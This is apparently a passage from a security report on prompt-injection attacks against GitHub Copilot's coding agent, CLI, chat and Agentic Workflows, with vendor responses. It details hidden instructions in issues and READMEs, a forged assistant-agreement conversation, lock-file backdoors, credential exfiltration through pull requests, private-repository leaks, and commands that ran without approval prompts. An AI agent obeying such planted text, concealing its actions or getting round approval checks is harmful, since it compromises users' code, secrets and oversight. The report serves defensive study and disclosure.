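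According to GitHub's documentation, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers or a project's configured setup steps. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

### A translation request with a backdoor

On 6 August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, which demonstrates how an attacker could use the coding agent to put a backdoor into someone else's software. It describes a small web application that the company built as a target, and an issue asking for the application to support Spanish and French. Such a request is useful, tedious and easy to describe, so a maintainer might well assign it to Copilot.

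The issue also contained instructions that the maintainer could not see. Trail of Bits considered hiding them in HTML comments but found that GitHub's software removed comments before Copilot received the text. Putting them in an image's description left a suspicious blank space on the page. The company finally used a different kind of HTML markup, whose contents reached the model but did not appear on github.com.

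To make the instructions convincing, Trail of Bits first had to find out how GitHub arranged the agent's prompt. It filed an issue asking Copilot to write the text it had received into a file, and Copilot did. The issue's title and description were in labelled sections, probably inside a message marked as coming from the user. The agent could not distinguish GitHub's labels from labels an attacker typed into the issue.

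Trail of Bits therefore wrote a short fake conversation and gave it its own label. In it, a person adds requirements to the task and the assistant agrees to them. The company included the agreement because the model is less likely to refuse instructions it seems to have already accepted. GitHub's own tester had used a related trick on agent mode when he imitated Copilot's system prompt.

In a harmless trial in Copilot Chat, the fake conversation contained instructions for how the assistant should respond if anyone requested a list of security vendors. When a user asked about the issue and then requested such a list, Copilot named Trail of Bits ten times.

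In the full attack, Trail of Bits used the fake conversation to ask the agent to run one extra command while installing a translation library. The conversation described the command as a security measure and gave the agent a reason not to mention it. The command downloaded and ran a script that carried out the rest of the attack. Trail of Bits gave the model as little to do as possible because each additional step would have given it another chance to refuse or make a mistake.

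### Why the firewall let the script through

The script had to come from an address that the firewall allowed. The agent's detailed log listed these addresses, including the GitHub host that serves individual files from public repositories. Anyone with a free account can put a file there, so Trail of Bits uploaded its script to a repository, and the agent downloaded it without triggering the firewall.

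The firewall could establish that the file came from GitHub, but this was very little evidence of who had written it. Trusting an entire host may be reasonable when it is a company's own download server, but not when millions of users share it, because an attacker can publish there as easily as anyone else.

The firewall supports narrower rules. An administrator who adds a full web address instead of a domain can limit access to one folder on a site and everything below it. GitHub file addresses include the name of the account that owns the repository, so such a rule could in principle admit only one owner's files. But the built-in entry covered the whole host, and narrowing it would have broken projects that download files from other people's repositories, which is a common and legitimate practice.

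GitHub designed the firewall mainly to stop code and secrets from leaking out. Trail of Bits instead used an allowed connection to bring hostile code in, and stole nothing during the agent's session.

### Hiding a package address in a lock file

Most programs depend on packages written by other people, and those packages have dependencies of their own. A project's lock file records exactly which version of each package to install and where to download it, so every developer and server gets the same software. The packaging tool writes this file automatically, and the file can be thousands of lines long.

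Suppose a project's lock file lists a package called `calendar`, version 2.1, and its download address. An attacker can change only the address, so that the next installation fetches a modified copy. Many lock files also record a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals whether a download has changed, but an attacker who can edit the address can usually edit the hash too.

The script made this kind of change to the entry for a legitimate package in the demonstration project. Trail of Bits chose the lock file because programmers rarely review changes to such files, and even more rarely check each address in them. The translation request also made a change to the lock file less suspicious, because supporting two more languages plausibly required a new library.

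Once the project had installed the altered package, the web application checked each incoming request for a particular header, a line of extra information sent with the request, and ran its contents as a command. In a test on a local copy, Trail of Bits used this to read the machine's list of user accounts. On a live site, an attacker could have used the backdoor to run commands remotely on the server with the same rights as the web application.

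### The maintainer still had to merge it

The backdoor could not affect the project's users until a maintainer merged the pull request and someone deployed the new version. The coding agent's restrictions worked as GitHub intended, since the agent wrote only to its own branch and could not merge anything. However, those restrictions did little to stop an attack whose goal was an ordinary pull request with one malicious line.

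Requiring a second reviewer would help only if that person examined the lock file. GitHub's current dependency scan might not help, because it looks for packages with known vulnerabilities, and a newly modified copy would have none on record. A simpler check that rejects any package address outside the project's usual download site would probably have been more effective.

Trail of Bits published the issue and the pull request so that readers could judge whether they would have noticed the attack. It did not report how often Copilot followed the instructions, or test the pull request on unsuspecting maintainers. The demonstration shows that the agent could plant the backdoor, but the claim that a reviewer would miss it is based on how programmers usually treat lock files. That inference is reasonable, though a project with strict dependency rules would be harder to fool.

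GitHub has not publicly linked any change to this demonstration. In November 2025, it wrote that it tries to remove information hidden by Unicode or HTML tags before text reaches an agent, so that the agent receives only what maintainers can clearly see. That description covers more than HTML comments and is broad enough to include the markup that Trail of Bits used, but no one has published a test showing that the original method now fails.

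The firewall still always allows GitHub's own hosts, according to its current documentation. Turning off the recommended list would not change that, so even with the stricter settings an administrator would need other defences against a script hosted on GitHub.

### An issue edited after the maintainer had read it

A maintainer could have found the hidden instructions in Trail of Bits' issue by opening its source text. In an earlier attack, described by adnanthekhan in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, that check could miss the instructions because an attacker could edit the issue in the short interval between a maintainer assigning it to Copilot and Copilot reading it.

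The attacker filed a genuine feature request. As soon as the maintainer assigned it to Copilot, the attacker added malicious instructions. After Copilot read the new version, the attacker restored the original text and deleted the edit from the issue's history. All this could happen within seconds. Unlike the patch-tool flaw in Codespaces, this was a true race condition, because the attacker changed the issue after the maintainer checked it and before Copilot read it.

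The instructions asked Copilot to add a workflow to the repository. Workflows can receive secrets that the coding agent itself does not get. GitHub required approval before any workflow that Copilot triggered could run, but not when someone else triggered the workflow. An attacker could open a pull request against Copilot's branch, and the new workflow would start at once, without the maintainer merging or approving anything. It would have access to the repository's secrets and a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access.

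adnanthekhan reported the flaw on 21 May 2025, two days after the agent's release. François Proulx of the company Boost Security found it independently a few days later. GitHub closed the workflow route within two days of the report and fixed the race in July, then paid a bounty on 31 July. In December 2025, it also stopped workflows of the type used in the attack from running in any version except the one on the repository's default branch. This gives some protection even if an attacker finds another way to make Copilot write a malicious workflow.

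GitHub treated the report as a high-severity vulnerability. adnanthekhan notes that the race was important to its severity. With the race, the instructions did not exist when the maintainer checked the issue. If someone had instead put them in a part of the issue that people seldom inspect, a careful maintainer could have found them.

adnanthekhan had submitted a second report about the same general behaviour, and the flaw it described was still present after the fixes, in a test on 2 December 2025. The details remain undisclosed.

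### Tokens published through a commit

On 15 April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack that made the coding agent reveal its credentials. He had developed it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) takes its name from command and control, the usual term for the servers that attackers use to direct infected computers. The attacker needed no such server because the instructions and the stolen data both travelled through GitHub.

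Guan had first used the method on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, and the group also got it to work on Google's Gemini CLI Action. A stranger's pull request or comment could trigger those agents automatically. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that a Copilot victim had to assign the issue.

The attacker filed an issue with a visible request and hidden instructions. After a maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, the agent followed the hidden instructions, collected credentials from its own environment and saved them in a file. It then committed the file and opened a pull request. Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository, so the attacker only had to view it to get the credentials. The attack got past the firewall, GitHub's scan for secrets in new commits, and its controls on which credentials the agent's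 commands could see.

GitHub has not announced a complete fix. The firewall cannot block the coding agent's access to GitHub, because the agent has to send its work there. Any public project that uses the agent therefore leaves pull requests open as an exfiltration channel. GitHub removed images from Copilot Chat with little loss to users, but it cannot remove pull requests from the coding agent, so it has to keep secrets away from the agent or recognise them before the commit leaves the runner.

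For the same reason, review of the pull request came too late. By the time a maintainer noticed Guan's unexplained file and closed the pull request, the attacker might already have copied the tokens. In Trail of Bits' demonstration, a maintainer who noticed the altered address could still prevent harm by rejecting the change.

### What the stolen tokens were worth

Guan recovered four credentials, including a GITHUB_TOKEN and a token for Copilot's service. GitHub issues each Actions job a short-lived GITHUB_TOKEN, so an attacker would have had to use it soon after the commit appeared. It is less clear how long the other three would have remained valid.

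Guan also warns that attackers could steal any other secret on a runner in all three products, including secrets that a project or organisation has defined. For Copilot, this applies only to secrets that someone has added for the agent, but these might include something much more valuable than a temporary token, such as a key to a company database.

The agent is confined to one repository, which also limits the damage. An injected instruction could not simply make it open the victim's other private projects, whereas Levi's attack in *GitLost* made an automatic workflow do that.

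### Did Copilot see HTML comments or not?

Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment. This appears to contradict Trail of Bits, which found in August 2025 that GitHub removed such comments before passing an issue to Copilot. It also conflicts with GitHub's documentation page *Risks and mitigations*, which states that text in an HTML comment "is not passed to Copilot coding agent". Microsoft's training material also still described the filter when Guan published his attack.

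There is good evidence that the hidden text reached the model in Guan's test. The visible part of his issue contained a short, rather odd request to debug the environment, but not the full command that Copilot ran. Copilot could hardly have produced that exact command without reading the hidden comment.

Trail of Bits could also have been right, because the two tests took place months apart. Guan began with Claude Code in October 2025 and then turned to Copilot. GitHub paid for the Copilot report in March 2026. GitHub updates the agent continually, so a change between the tests could have weakened or bypassed the filter without anyone noticing.

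Alternatively, the filter may have covered only one of the routes by which an issue could reach the model. For example, GitHub might have removed the comment from the description when it built the first prompt, while a tool that the agent used later fetched the original text. VS Code's confirmation for sensitive files had a similar gap.

Neither GitHub nor Guan has explained the difference, so both possibilities remain open. The most defensible reading is that GitHub intended to remove HTML comments and did so when Trail of Bits tested the agent, but the protection failed in at least one later case. GitHub's November 2025 promise to remove masked text does not settle the question, because it is unclear whether Guan ran his test before or after it.

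Whichever explanation is right, maintainers can protect themselves by opening the source of a stranger's issue before assigning it to Copilot. This takes a few seconds and would have exposed the hidden text in both Trail of Bits' and Guan's attacks.

### A $500 bounty and no advisory

GitHub initially closed Guan's report. It called the problem a known issue that did not present a significant security risk, and said it could not reproduce the result. Guan responded with evidence from the agent's software that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub then reopened the report, marked it as resolved and paid him $500.

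In its final reply, GitHub called the weakness a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure further. This was not a fix, although the report's status was "resolved". GitHub has not since announced a change that closes the route Guan used. The organisation-wide firewall settings arrived twelve days before he published, but they would not have stopped an attack that sent data through GitHub itself.

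GitHub's first response is hard to defend. If engineers had built a control to keep tokens away from the agent's commands, a report that the control failed deserved attention even if they already knew about the weakness. The eventual payment at least fits GitHub's bounty rules for prompt injection.

In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, The Register's Jessica Lyons (2026) reported that none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory, and that none answered questions about it. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their projects to vulnerable versions and might never learn of the danger. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, vulnerability scanners will not flag the problem without a CVE.

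These objections apply less to Copilot than to the other two products. A project can stay on one version of an Actions add-on for years, but GitHub runs the coding agent as a service and can update it for everyone at once, so a scanner would have no old copy to find. The Next Web also writes of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, but neither Guan nor Lyons identifies a real victim of the Copilot attack.

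An advisory would still have been useful. Guan recommends that maintainers look for hidden comments in issues they previously assigned to Copilot, but they are unlikely to do so if they haven't heard of the attack. With a warning, they could also have checked the agent's old pull requests for unexplained files and replaced any long-lived secrets they had given it.

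## GitLost: private repositories leaked by an automatic workflow

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate product from the Copilot coding agent, lets a team run an AI agent automatically. The agent can work across several repositories if the team supplies a suitable credential. In July 2026, Sasi Levi of Noma Security showed that such a workflow could publish a private file in reply to an issue. Levi named the attack GitLost.

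### Automation written in plain language

An ordinary Actions workflow lists the exact steps to run. An agentic workflow starts as a Markdown file. A short header sets the workflow's trigger, permissions, AI engine and allowed kinds of output, and the text below it describes the job in everyday English. A compiler turns the file into a standard Actions workflow, and when that workflow runs, the AI agent works out how to do the job.

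GitHub suggested using agents to write a daily report on a project's recent activity, label new issues, investigate failed tests and keep documentation up to date. Some of these jobs run on a schedule, while others start when something happens in the repository, such as someone opening or assigning an issue. This automation appeals to large projects. Franck Nijhof, who leads the home-automation project Home Assistant, told GitHub that no human could keep track of its thousands of open issues. But the agent may then be the first to read what a stranger has written.

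Besides Copilot, GitHub lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini as possible engines. The product entered technical preview in February 2026, and GitHub (2026) announced a public preview on 11 June.

### The safeguards GitHub advertised

GitHub expected attackers to try prompt injection. GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) assumes that an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and "abuse legitimate channels" to do harm. It also mentions that a hijacked agent could hide stolen secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments.

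The resulting design is stricter than the coding agent's in some respects. The agent runs in an isolated container behind a firewall. It never holds the GitHub credential, which stays in a separate gateway that passes the agent's requests to GitHub's MCP server. This would make it much harder to steal tokens from the agent's environment, as Guan did with the coding agent.

By default, the agent can read from GitHub but not write to it. To post a comment or open a pull request, it submits a proposal through a system called safe outputs. After the agent finishes, other software checks whether the workflow's author allowed that type of action and whether the agent has exceeded the permitted number. It also removes secrets and other unwanted content, such as web addresses. GitHub's launch post mentions a further guardrail check by an AI model, which typically raised the number of paid Copilot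 requests per run from one to two.

### A private file in a public comment

The workflow in Levi's demonstration started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in response. It also had read access to other repositories, including a private one.

The issue looked like a message from a sales executive following up on a customer meeting, and it included a request for the contents of a file in the private repository. The agent treated the request as part of its task, fetched the file through GitHub's MCP server and put the text in its reply. The safe-outputs system then posted the reply under the public issue, where anyone could read it.

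Levi used Noma's own repositories, and the private file was a README with a heading and a few words of test text. The agent also returned the README of a public repository. A third repository, also public, had no README, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The demonstration exposed nothing valuable, but the agent would have had the same access to source code or an unpublished bug report.

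The attacker needed no server, as in Guan's attack on the coding agent. The workflow normally posted its output as a public comment, so the firewall had nothing to block.

Safe outputs did not stop the leak either, although they seem to have worked as designed, since the workflow had permission to post a comment and it posted one. The leaked text was a README, which a filter for passwords or suspicious links would not be expected to remove. MCP Directory's *GitLost* (2026), an analysis on a website about MCP servers, examined the compiled workflow in Noma's public repository. It found one set of rules for which repositories the agent could read and another for which actions it could take. Neither set checked whether text from a private repository was about to appear in a public one.

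How much the victim has to do depends on the event that starts the workflow. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the test issue, while MCP Directory reports that the researchers assigned it themselves. Either way, the demonstrated attack needed an assignment that an outsider could not simply make. Levi tested other triggers and found that they also worked. If a workflow runs on every new issue, an attacker can start it by opening one, without any action by the organisation.

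### Claude, not Copilot, probably ran the demonstration

Levi describes Agentic Workflows as "backed by Claude or GitHub Copilot" but does not say which one leaked the file, and the published accounts disagree. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), based on research that Noma shared before publication, says that Copilot processed the issue and that the researchers bypassed Copilot's guardrails. But MCP Directory reproduces the workflow file's header, which selects Claude as the engine and Claude Opus 4.6 as the model.

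The workflow file is better evidence than a news report, because Actions runs what the file specifies and journalists could easily have used "Copilot" to mean any AI agent on GitHub. The file isn't conclusive, because Noma could have edited it after the recorded run, or tested both engines and published only one test. Still, the demonstration most likely used Claude, so GitLost should not count as a proven exploit of Copilot.

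GitLost does reveal a risk for people who choose Copilot as the engine. The gateway, the safe outputs and the credential for other repositories belong to the workflow, so a Copilot agent with the same settings could read the same private file and post it in the same place. Whether it would follow the planted request might depend on which model Copilot was using. Copilot also offers Claude models, but with different standing instructions and tools.

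The result applies much less to other Copilot products. Using Copilot Chat or agent mode does not set up a workflow that answers strangers' issues automatically. The coding agent does work on issues, but its restriction to one repository would have prevented it from reading Noma's private file.

### How a small change of wording got the request through

Levi tried several versions of the request and found that adding one ordinary connecting word made the model carry out a request it would otherwise have refused. According to Expert Insights, the model rejected the instruction on its own but accepted it as a continuation of a task already under way. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) similarly said that the request was the same but the guardrail classified it differently.

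This explanation is plausible, but Levi did not publish the number of attempts or the success rate for each wording. Language models can respond differently to the same text from one run to the next, so a refusal followed by a success does not prove that the added word made the difference. SiliconANGLE notes that Noma reported a similar keyword effect in April, in its GrafanaGhost research, which makes the explanation somewhat more believable.

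It is also unclear which guardrail the wording bypassed. Levi writes that the model reframed its output instead of refusing, which suggests that the wording bypassed the model's own training or instructions. MCP Directory says it bypassed the separate check that examines proposed output for suspicious content. If that check ran in the demonstration, it must have let the comment through too, but not necessarily because of the same word.

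Either way, blocking that word would achieve very little. Hostile requests are especially hard to filter in this workflow because its author wanted the agent to answer questions in issues, and the planted request was a question in an issue. The model could recognise it as hostile only by considering who was asking, what they were entitled to know and who would see the answer. Levi disguised who was asking by writing the issue as if it came from a colleague.

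### The credential decided how much could leak

According to MCP Directory, the workflow's header specified only read permissions, which applied only to the repository that contained the workflow. Access to the private repository came from a separate, broader token that the researchers had supplied.

Suppose a bakery has a public repository for its website and private ones for its recipes and payroll software. It sets up a workflow to answer questions about the website. If the workflow's credential covers only the website repository, a hostile issue can make the agent post a foolish answer or repeat code that is already public. The same issue, and the same mistake by the model, could expose the recipes or the payroll code if the credential covers all three repositories.

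GitGuardian argues on this basis that the injection starts an incident but the agent's access determines the damage. The company sells tools for managing credentials, so it has a commercial reason to stress them, but GitLost supports its argument well. The token was read-only, so the agent could not have altered or deleted the private code. The attacker never obtained the token, and so could steal only what the agent could be made to read and repeat.

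Levi's statement that an attacker only had to find an organisation using Agentic Workflows, open an issue and wait is therefore too broad. The organisation also had to run a workflow that read strangers' text, had a credential for private repositories and replied publicly, which are the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Levi's issue gave the private repository's name. An outside attacker would also have to know or guess that name, or get the agent to list the repositories it could access.

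No one has published a count of workflows with this combination, but some probably exist, since a single token for the whole organisation is easier to set up than one for each project. GitHub promoted work across repositories at launch, listing a design pattern for it and quoting an executive at Carvana, an online car dealer, who praised agents for making changes "that span multiple repositories". Such work is legitimate, but it doesn't require the same agent to answer public issues.

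In May 2025, more than a year before GitLost, Willison wrote about a similar attack, in which a public issue led a developer's agent to access private repositories through GitHub's MCP server. In that case, a person had asked the agent to look at the issues, but an agentic workflow can process them without that request.

### GitHub's response and the search for victims

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing, and Levi says GitHub knew the details were being published. The disclosure has no CVE. When MCP Directory published its analysis, it had found no code fix or public statement from GitHub.

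Noma had suggested that GitHub add a note to its documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web reported on 8 July that GitHub had not added the note and had not answered questions from The Register. Later that month, Kiteworks, another security vendor, stated in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub had updated its documentation. Kiteworks does not quote the new text or say where it appears, so this is weak evidence of a change. A developer quoted by MCP Directory said that even before the disclosure became public, the documentation advised users to limit access to the minimum set of repositories.

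Users can enforce that advice through the workflow's settings. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* recommends restricting the GitHub tools to the current repository, which would have stopped the agent from reading Noma's private file even with the broad token. It also recommends showing the agent only text that meets a set level of trust. That is safer, but impractical for a project that wants its agent to help strangers, because the agent needs to read at least some of their issues.

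Cross (2026) wrote in September, in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, that no one had confirmed a real attack using GitLost. But Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it had seen related prompt injection attempts in public repositories whose workflows used AI tools from several vendors, so attackers, or perhaps other researchers, had noticed this kind of automation before Levi published.

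### Product flaw or excessive access?

Several developers objected to Noma's disclosure in comments on the test issue. One pointed out that the researchers had chosen to create a token for private repositories and give it to an AI. A commenter on Hacker News compared this to giving an ordinary automated job access to secrets and running it on strangers' pull requests, a mistake that security engineers have warned about for years. Wing Security's *GitLost isn’t a bug but it is your problem* also blames the agent's permissions, although the company sells software that monitors such permissions.

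The objection is right about this particular leak, because the default permissions did not cover the private repository and somebody had to extend them. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration always has to create the conditions it tests. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't show that those conditions are common.

GitHub still bears some responsibility, because it sold the product on its ability to contain an agent that was following injected instructions. Its software had the information that the file came from a private repository and that the comment would be public, so it could have detected the conflict without a language model. In March, GitHub had promised to add, "in the coming months", controls based on whether repositories were public or private. A working rule of that kind would have stopped Levi's leak however the issue was worded.

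GitLost is probably best described as an unsafe configuration that the product should have caught. GitHub could, for example, require a maintainer to approve any public comment from a run that has read a private repository before the comment is posted. This would slow down some legitimate workflows, such as one that uses private code to answer a customer's question, but a mistake in those workflows could also publish something confidential.

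## Reports that GitHub did not treat as vulnerabilities

The developers who objected to the GitLost disclosure thought Noma had caused the leak by giving an agent too much access. GitHub and Microsoft have answered some reports about Copilot similarly, arguing that a user who trusts a folder, approves a command or turns on an automatic mode accepts the risk. Researchers reply that users often cannot judge what they are agreeing to, and that repeated requests for approval wear them down.

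The companies' starting point is reasonable, because programmers have always taken a risk when they run code from a stranger's project, and no tool that runs commands for people can guarantee that every one is harmless. But Copilot has also made it riskier to read a stranger's project, which used to be fairly safe. A request to summarise one can now end with a command running on the user's computer.

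### Trusting the folder

In July 2025, Tenable tried to tell GitHub about a prompt injection that used a file name. In agent mode, VS Code added the names of the project's files to the user's prompt. A file name written as an instruction could make the model open that file and follow the text inside. In Tenable's test with Claude Sonnet 4, Copilot then ran a set-up script that sent a system file to an outside server. The user's message could be as simple as "hello". The method did not always work, and Tenable gave no success rate.

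Tenable waited almost three months for a decision. GitHub accepted reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. In August, Tenable noticed that Copilot Chat had become open source and that the project's security instructions directed researchers to Microsoft, so it reported the problem there. Tenable did not see Microsoft's requests for a video until September, which caused some of the later delay. On 3 October, Microsoft replied that the behaviour fitted the intended design of Workspace Trust and was not a vulnerability. Tenable reproduced the attack again on 20 October, and Microsoft said two days later that it was sharing the information with its engineers.

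Microsoft's answer is partly reasonable, because the user had agreed to trust the folder and the strange file name was visible. But users have to trust the folder before they can ask Copilot what the project contains. Tenable notes that some of the actions that followed still needed approval, even after the user trusted the folder.

A trust prompt may not disclose everything that accepting it will do. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI found that Copilot CLI and three rival tools started a project's MCP servers as soon as the developer trusted the folder, according to its later report *SymJack* (2026). Accepting the prompt could therefore let a stranger's code run before the developer had asked the agent to do anything.

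The argument from trust is weakest when the user cannot see the hostile text. In March 2025, the company Pillar Security disclosed an attack it called the Rules File Backdoor. An attacker uses invisible Unicode characters to hide instructions in a Copilot instruction file, and Copilot's suggestions then follow them. A programmer could read the whole file before adopting it and see only ordinary advice about the project.

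According to theorydelta, an online field guide, GitHub declined to patch Copilot's handling of hidden characters. GitHub added a warning banner for these characters to its website on 1 May 2025, but the banner does not stop Copilot from following the hidden text. The guide also describes the characters as invisible to reviewers everywhere except github.com, which is probably too strong because VS Code displayed warnings in Rehberger's tests for Embrace The Red that August.

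GitHub later gave an argument against its own position in its November 2025 security principles. It wrote that assigning the coding agent an issue containing invisible instructions could cause a security incident because the maintainer "would not have been aware of these invisible directives". Someone who adopts an instruction file containing invisible instructions would not be aware of them either. A stranger can file an issue without help, whereas someone has to add an instruction file to the project, but developers routinely copy such files from public collections.

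### Approving the command

*RCE via Indirect Prompt Injection in VSCode with Github Copilot*, a December 2025 post by veganmosfet, describes a user who asks Copilot to download a repository and summarise it. Copilot requests permission to run the download command. The user, already annoyed by prompts, allows all commands for the rest of the session instead of only that one.

The repository's README contained a hidden comment that sent Copilot to an outside website. Instructions there led it to download and run a program with no more prompts. Copilot was using Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model never examined the program because it was saved straight to disk without entering the conversation. The post does not mention a report to GitHub or Microsoft, and neither company appears to have responded to it.

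GitHub could fairly say that this user had a safer option, because VS Code offered to approve only the single command and clearly labelled the broader approval. But the user chose the broader approval before Copilot had read anything in the repository. Nobody could have judged the later commands then, because the model had not yet proposed them.

The reports also assume that annoyed users will click through approval prompts. veganmosfet jokes that this never happens in reality, but did not observe other people using Copilot. Tenable likewise suggests that people in agent mode may approve actions rapidly without fully understanding them, but offers no measurements. The assumption is plausible, and Microsoft can hardly reject it, since VS Code's own documentation warns that repeated approvals reduce attention. Still, these reports cannot show how many users would have clicked through.

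Tenable shows that an attacker can reduce the number of approvals needed from the victim by putting a ready-made script in the project, although this takes more files. Running a set-up script is a plausible step in many projects, so even a user who read the approval prompt might have allowed it. But the prompt was accurate, and a sceptical user could have opened the script before approving it.

Reading carefully would have helped much less against the SymJack attack, which Adversa AI tested on six coding agents, including Copilot CLI. A hostile project's instruction file told the agent to copy what looked like a video into a documentation folder. The developer approved the copy, but it overwrote the agent's configuration. The next time the developer started the agent, it ran the attacker's program.

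The prompts showed the command as written instead of the file it would change, so even an attentive developer would have had misleading information. Copilot warned about some destinations outside the project without giving the real target, and it did not warn about a configuration file inside the project.

Adversa AI argues that a prompt obtains informed consent only if it describes the action accurately and gives the user enough context to judge whether the action is safe. The company sells AI security products and has an interest in finding such gaps, but its first condition is a sensible minimum, and Copilot's prompt did not meet it. The second is much harder to meet, because a developer may need to know a lot about a project to judge whether one command in it is safe.

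GitHub had not replied when Adversa AI published its findings, so it is unclear whether GitHub would defend the prompt, as other vendors did. OpenAI pointed out that the user had approved the copy, and Google classed the attack as something users do to themselves. Anthropic also rejected the report, but a later version of Claude Code showed where the copy would actually end up, which suggests that the missing information was practical to provide.

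Some attacks also cannot be blamed on a user. Adversa AI notes that automated build machines often trust their workspace and approve tool calls by default so that jobs do not stall. On those machines, a single pull request can trigger the same sequence without anyone's approval. The team chose how to configure the machine, but the attacker opened the pull request.

### Turning on autopilot

In October 2026, Adversa AI reported that a web page could make Copilot CLI leak a developer's secrets in autopilot mode, in which the tool carries out a task without stopping to ask. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes the test, in which the developer asked Copilot to read a page that contained scrambled instructions and the means to unscramble them. Copilot decoded the instructions itself and then treated them as its own plan.

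Twenty-eight seconds later, the attacker's server had received the kind of file that holds production passwords and keys. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

The instructions were scrambled to get past filters that check the page for hostile text, and they become readable only when the model decodes them. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* calls the technique Cryptographic Context Injection and describes its use against two other AI systems, Grok and Gemini. The system decrypts the text in its own code-execution environment, so the result looks more trustworthy than text a stranger wrote on a page.

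GitHub declined to treat the Copilot finding as a vulnerability because, Heaton reports, the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. GitHub's argument is strongest in this case, because Copilot CLI is supposed to ask by default before it contacts an outside address, and the user had given up that protection. Autopilot is meant to remove those interruptions, so GitHub could not restore all of them without removing the feature.

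The argument still requires a lot of the user. Almost every web page is untrusted content in this sense, including documentation that a programmer might reasonably ask an agent to read. Even someone who inspected this page's source could not have read the instructions. It is fair to expect users to know that autopilot is risky in general, but they could not have recognised this page as more dangerous than another.

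The attack's success also depended on the model. Heaton reports that one model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused it, but does not give the number of attempts behind the 50%. Adversa AI says that when model selection is set to Auto, the user "does not choose, and does not see" which model handles the session. If Auto picked the vulnerable model for one session in four, for example, about one attack in eight would succeed, but the real share of sessions is unknown.

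GitHub therefore controlled part of the risk that it assigned to the user. When autopilot is on, it could keep Auto from choosing a model known to follow such instructions. Heaton advises users to pick the model themselves and to keep approval prompts on when the agent reads unfamiliar material. That is good advice, but picking a model requires knowing how each one behaves, and GitHub is much better placed to test that.

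### A command that ran without permission

On 25 February 2026, the AI security company PromptArmor reported a case in which the user had made none of these risky choices. Its report, *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*, describes a developer who downloads an open-source project and asks Copilot for help with the code. Instructions in the project's README make Copilot fetch a malicious program and run it without an approval prompt.

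Copilot CLI could normally skip the prompt in three situations:

- The user had already allowed that command to run automatically.
- The user had turned on auto-approve.
- The command was on a built-in list of commands that Copilot considered read-only.

PromptArmor used the third. One command on the list could start other programs, which Copilot's software did not recognise when it checked the request, so it approved the whole line as harmless. A separate check was supposed to ask before Copilot contacted an outside address, but it also failed because it depended on recognising the same download command.

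PromptArmor had first confirmed that both protections were on. When it asked Copilot to make an ordinary web request, Copilot requested permission. The attack therefore succeeded in the default configuration, against a user who had good reason to expect to be asked.

Copilot ran the command without asking, although the warning it displays in a new folder reads, "With your permission, Copilot may execute code or bash commands in this folder." GitHub might regard starting Copilot in a folder of unfamiliar code as accepting a risk, but a user who accepted those terms had agreed only to commands run with permission. The effect was the same as in CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft treated as a vulnerability and in which injected text removed approval without the user's choice.

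GitHub closed the report the next day. It told PromptArmor that it had validated the finding but considered it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", and that it might make the function stricter in future. GitHub did not explain why it considered the risk insignificant, and it did not say in its reply that the user was responsible.

The demonstrated flaw affected only macOS. PromptArmor says it found others that affected Windows or every operating system, including ways to read and write files, but withheld the details because GitHub had not fixed these flaws. Users could configure the CLI to block particular commands, but PromptArmor warned that this would not cover every command an attacker might use.

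### GitHub's own standard

GitHub's refusal is hard to reconcile with its bounty rules and its 2025 audit of agent mode, because PromptArmor's attack fits descriptions in both. The rules can cover prompt injections that skip a required confirmation, and in the audit GitHub described as vulnerabilities several exploits that could leak tokens or run code "without any user confirmation".

Eight days after closing that report, GitHub published an advisory for a very similar flaw in the same tool. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-29783*, an entry from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, explains that the CLI let read-only commands run without approval but required it for others. An attacker could disguise a harmful command so that Copilot classified it as read-only. The entry lists prompt injection through repository files as one way to exploit the flaw. GitHub fixed it in version 0.0.423.

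OSV's *GHSA-g8r9-g2v8-jv6f* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory in a public vulnerability database, rates this flaw 7.5, or high. The score is already lower because the victim has to do something, such as ask Copilot about a downloaded project, but needing that action does not make the flaw a user error.

GitHub also issued a CVE for a later case in which the user had approved nothing. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45033* describes a project with a malicious git repository nested inside it. When Copilot CLI performed routine git operations there, git could run the attacker's commands without the user's knowledge. Copilot CLI version 1.0.43 fixed this.

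GitHub may already have known about PromptArmor's flaw from another report, perhaps the one that led to the March advisory. Companies commonly refuse to pay twice for the same discovery. That would explain why GitHub called the flaw a known issue, but not why it called the risk insignificant. GitHub had used almost the same words when it first closed Guan's report, which it later reopened, so the wording may be a standard reply more than a considered judgement of each case.

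No public source links PromptArmor's report to the March advisory, so it is unclear whether version 0.0.423 also stopped the attack PromptArmor demonstrated. Unless GitHub clarifies this in its release notes, companies that keep Copilot CLI up to date have no easy way to know whether the approval prompts now cover the command that bypassed them in February.

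## Protections now in place and what has been measured

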